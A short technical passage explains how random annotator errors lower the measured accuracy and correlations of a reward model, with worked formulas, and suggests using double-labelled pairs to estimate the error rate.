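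Random labelling errors make a reward model look worse than it is. If annotators pick the wrong response in a share ε of pairs, regardless of the scores, a true pairwise accuracy of a is measured as ε + a(1 − 2ε). An accuracy of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 when ε is 10% and as 0.71 when ε is 15%, so careless labelling can look like a decline in the reward model. Two independent annotators with the same error rate agree on (1 − ε)² + ε² of pairs, which is 82% when ε is 10% and 75% when ε is 15%. Having two people label some of the frozen pairs each period therefore gives an estimate of ε.

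Correlations also shrink, by a factor of the square root of the labels' reliability. At the reliability of 0.59 found for repeated ratings of research ideas, a true correlation of 0.70 would be measured as 0.54. Tail excess on graded outcomes doesn't shrink when label errors average zero, because they cancel out of a mean, but errors that favour one style of response don't cancel. A careful second opinion is therefore most useful on high-scoring responses where the usual label and an independent judge disagree.
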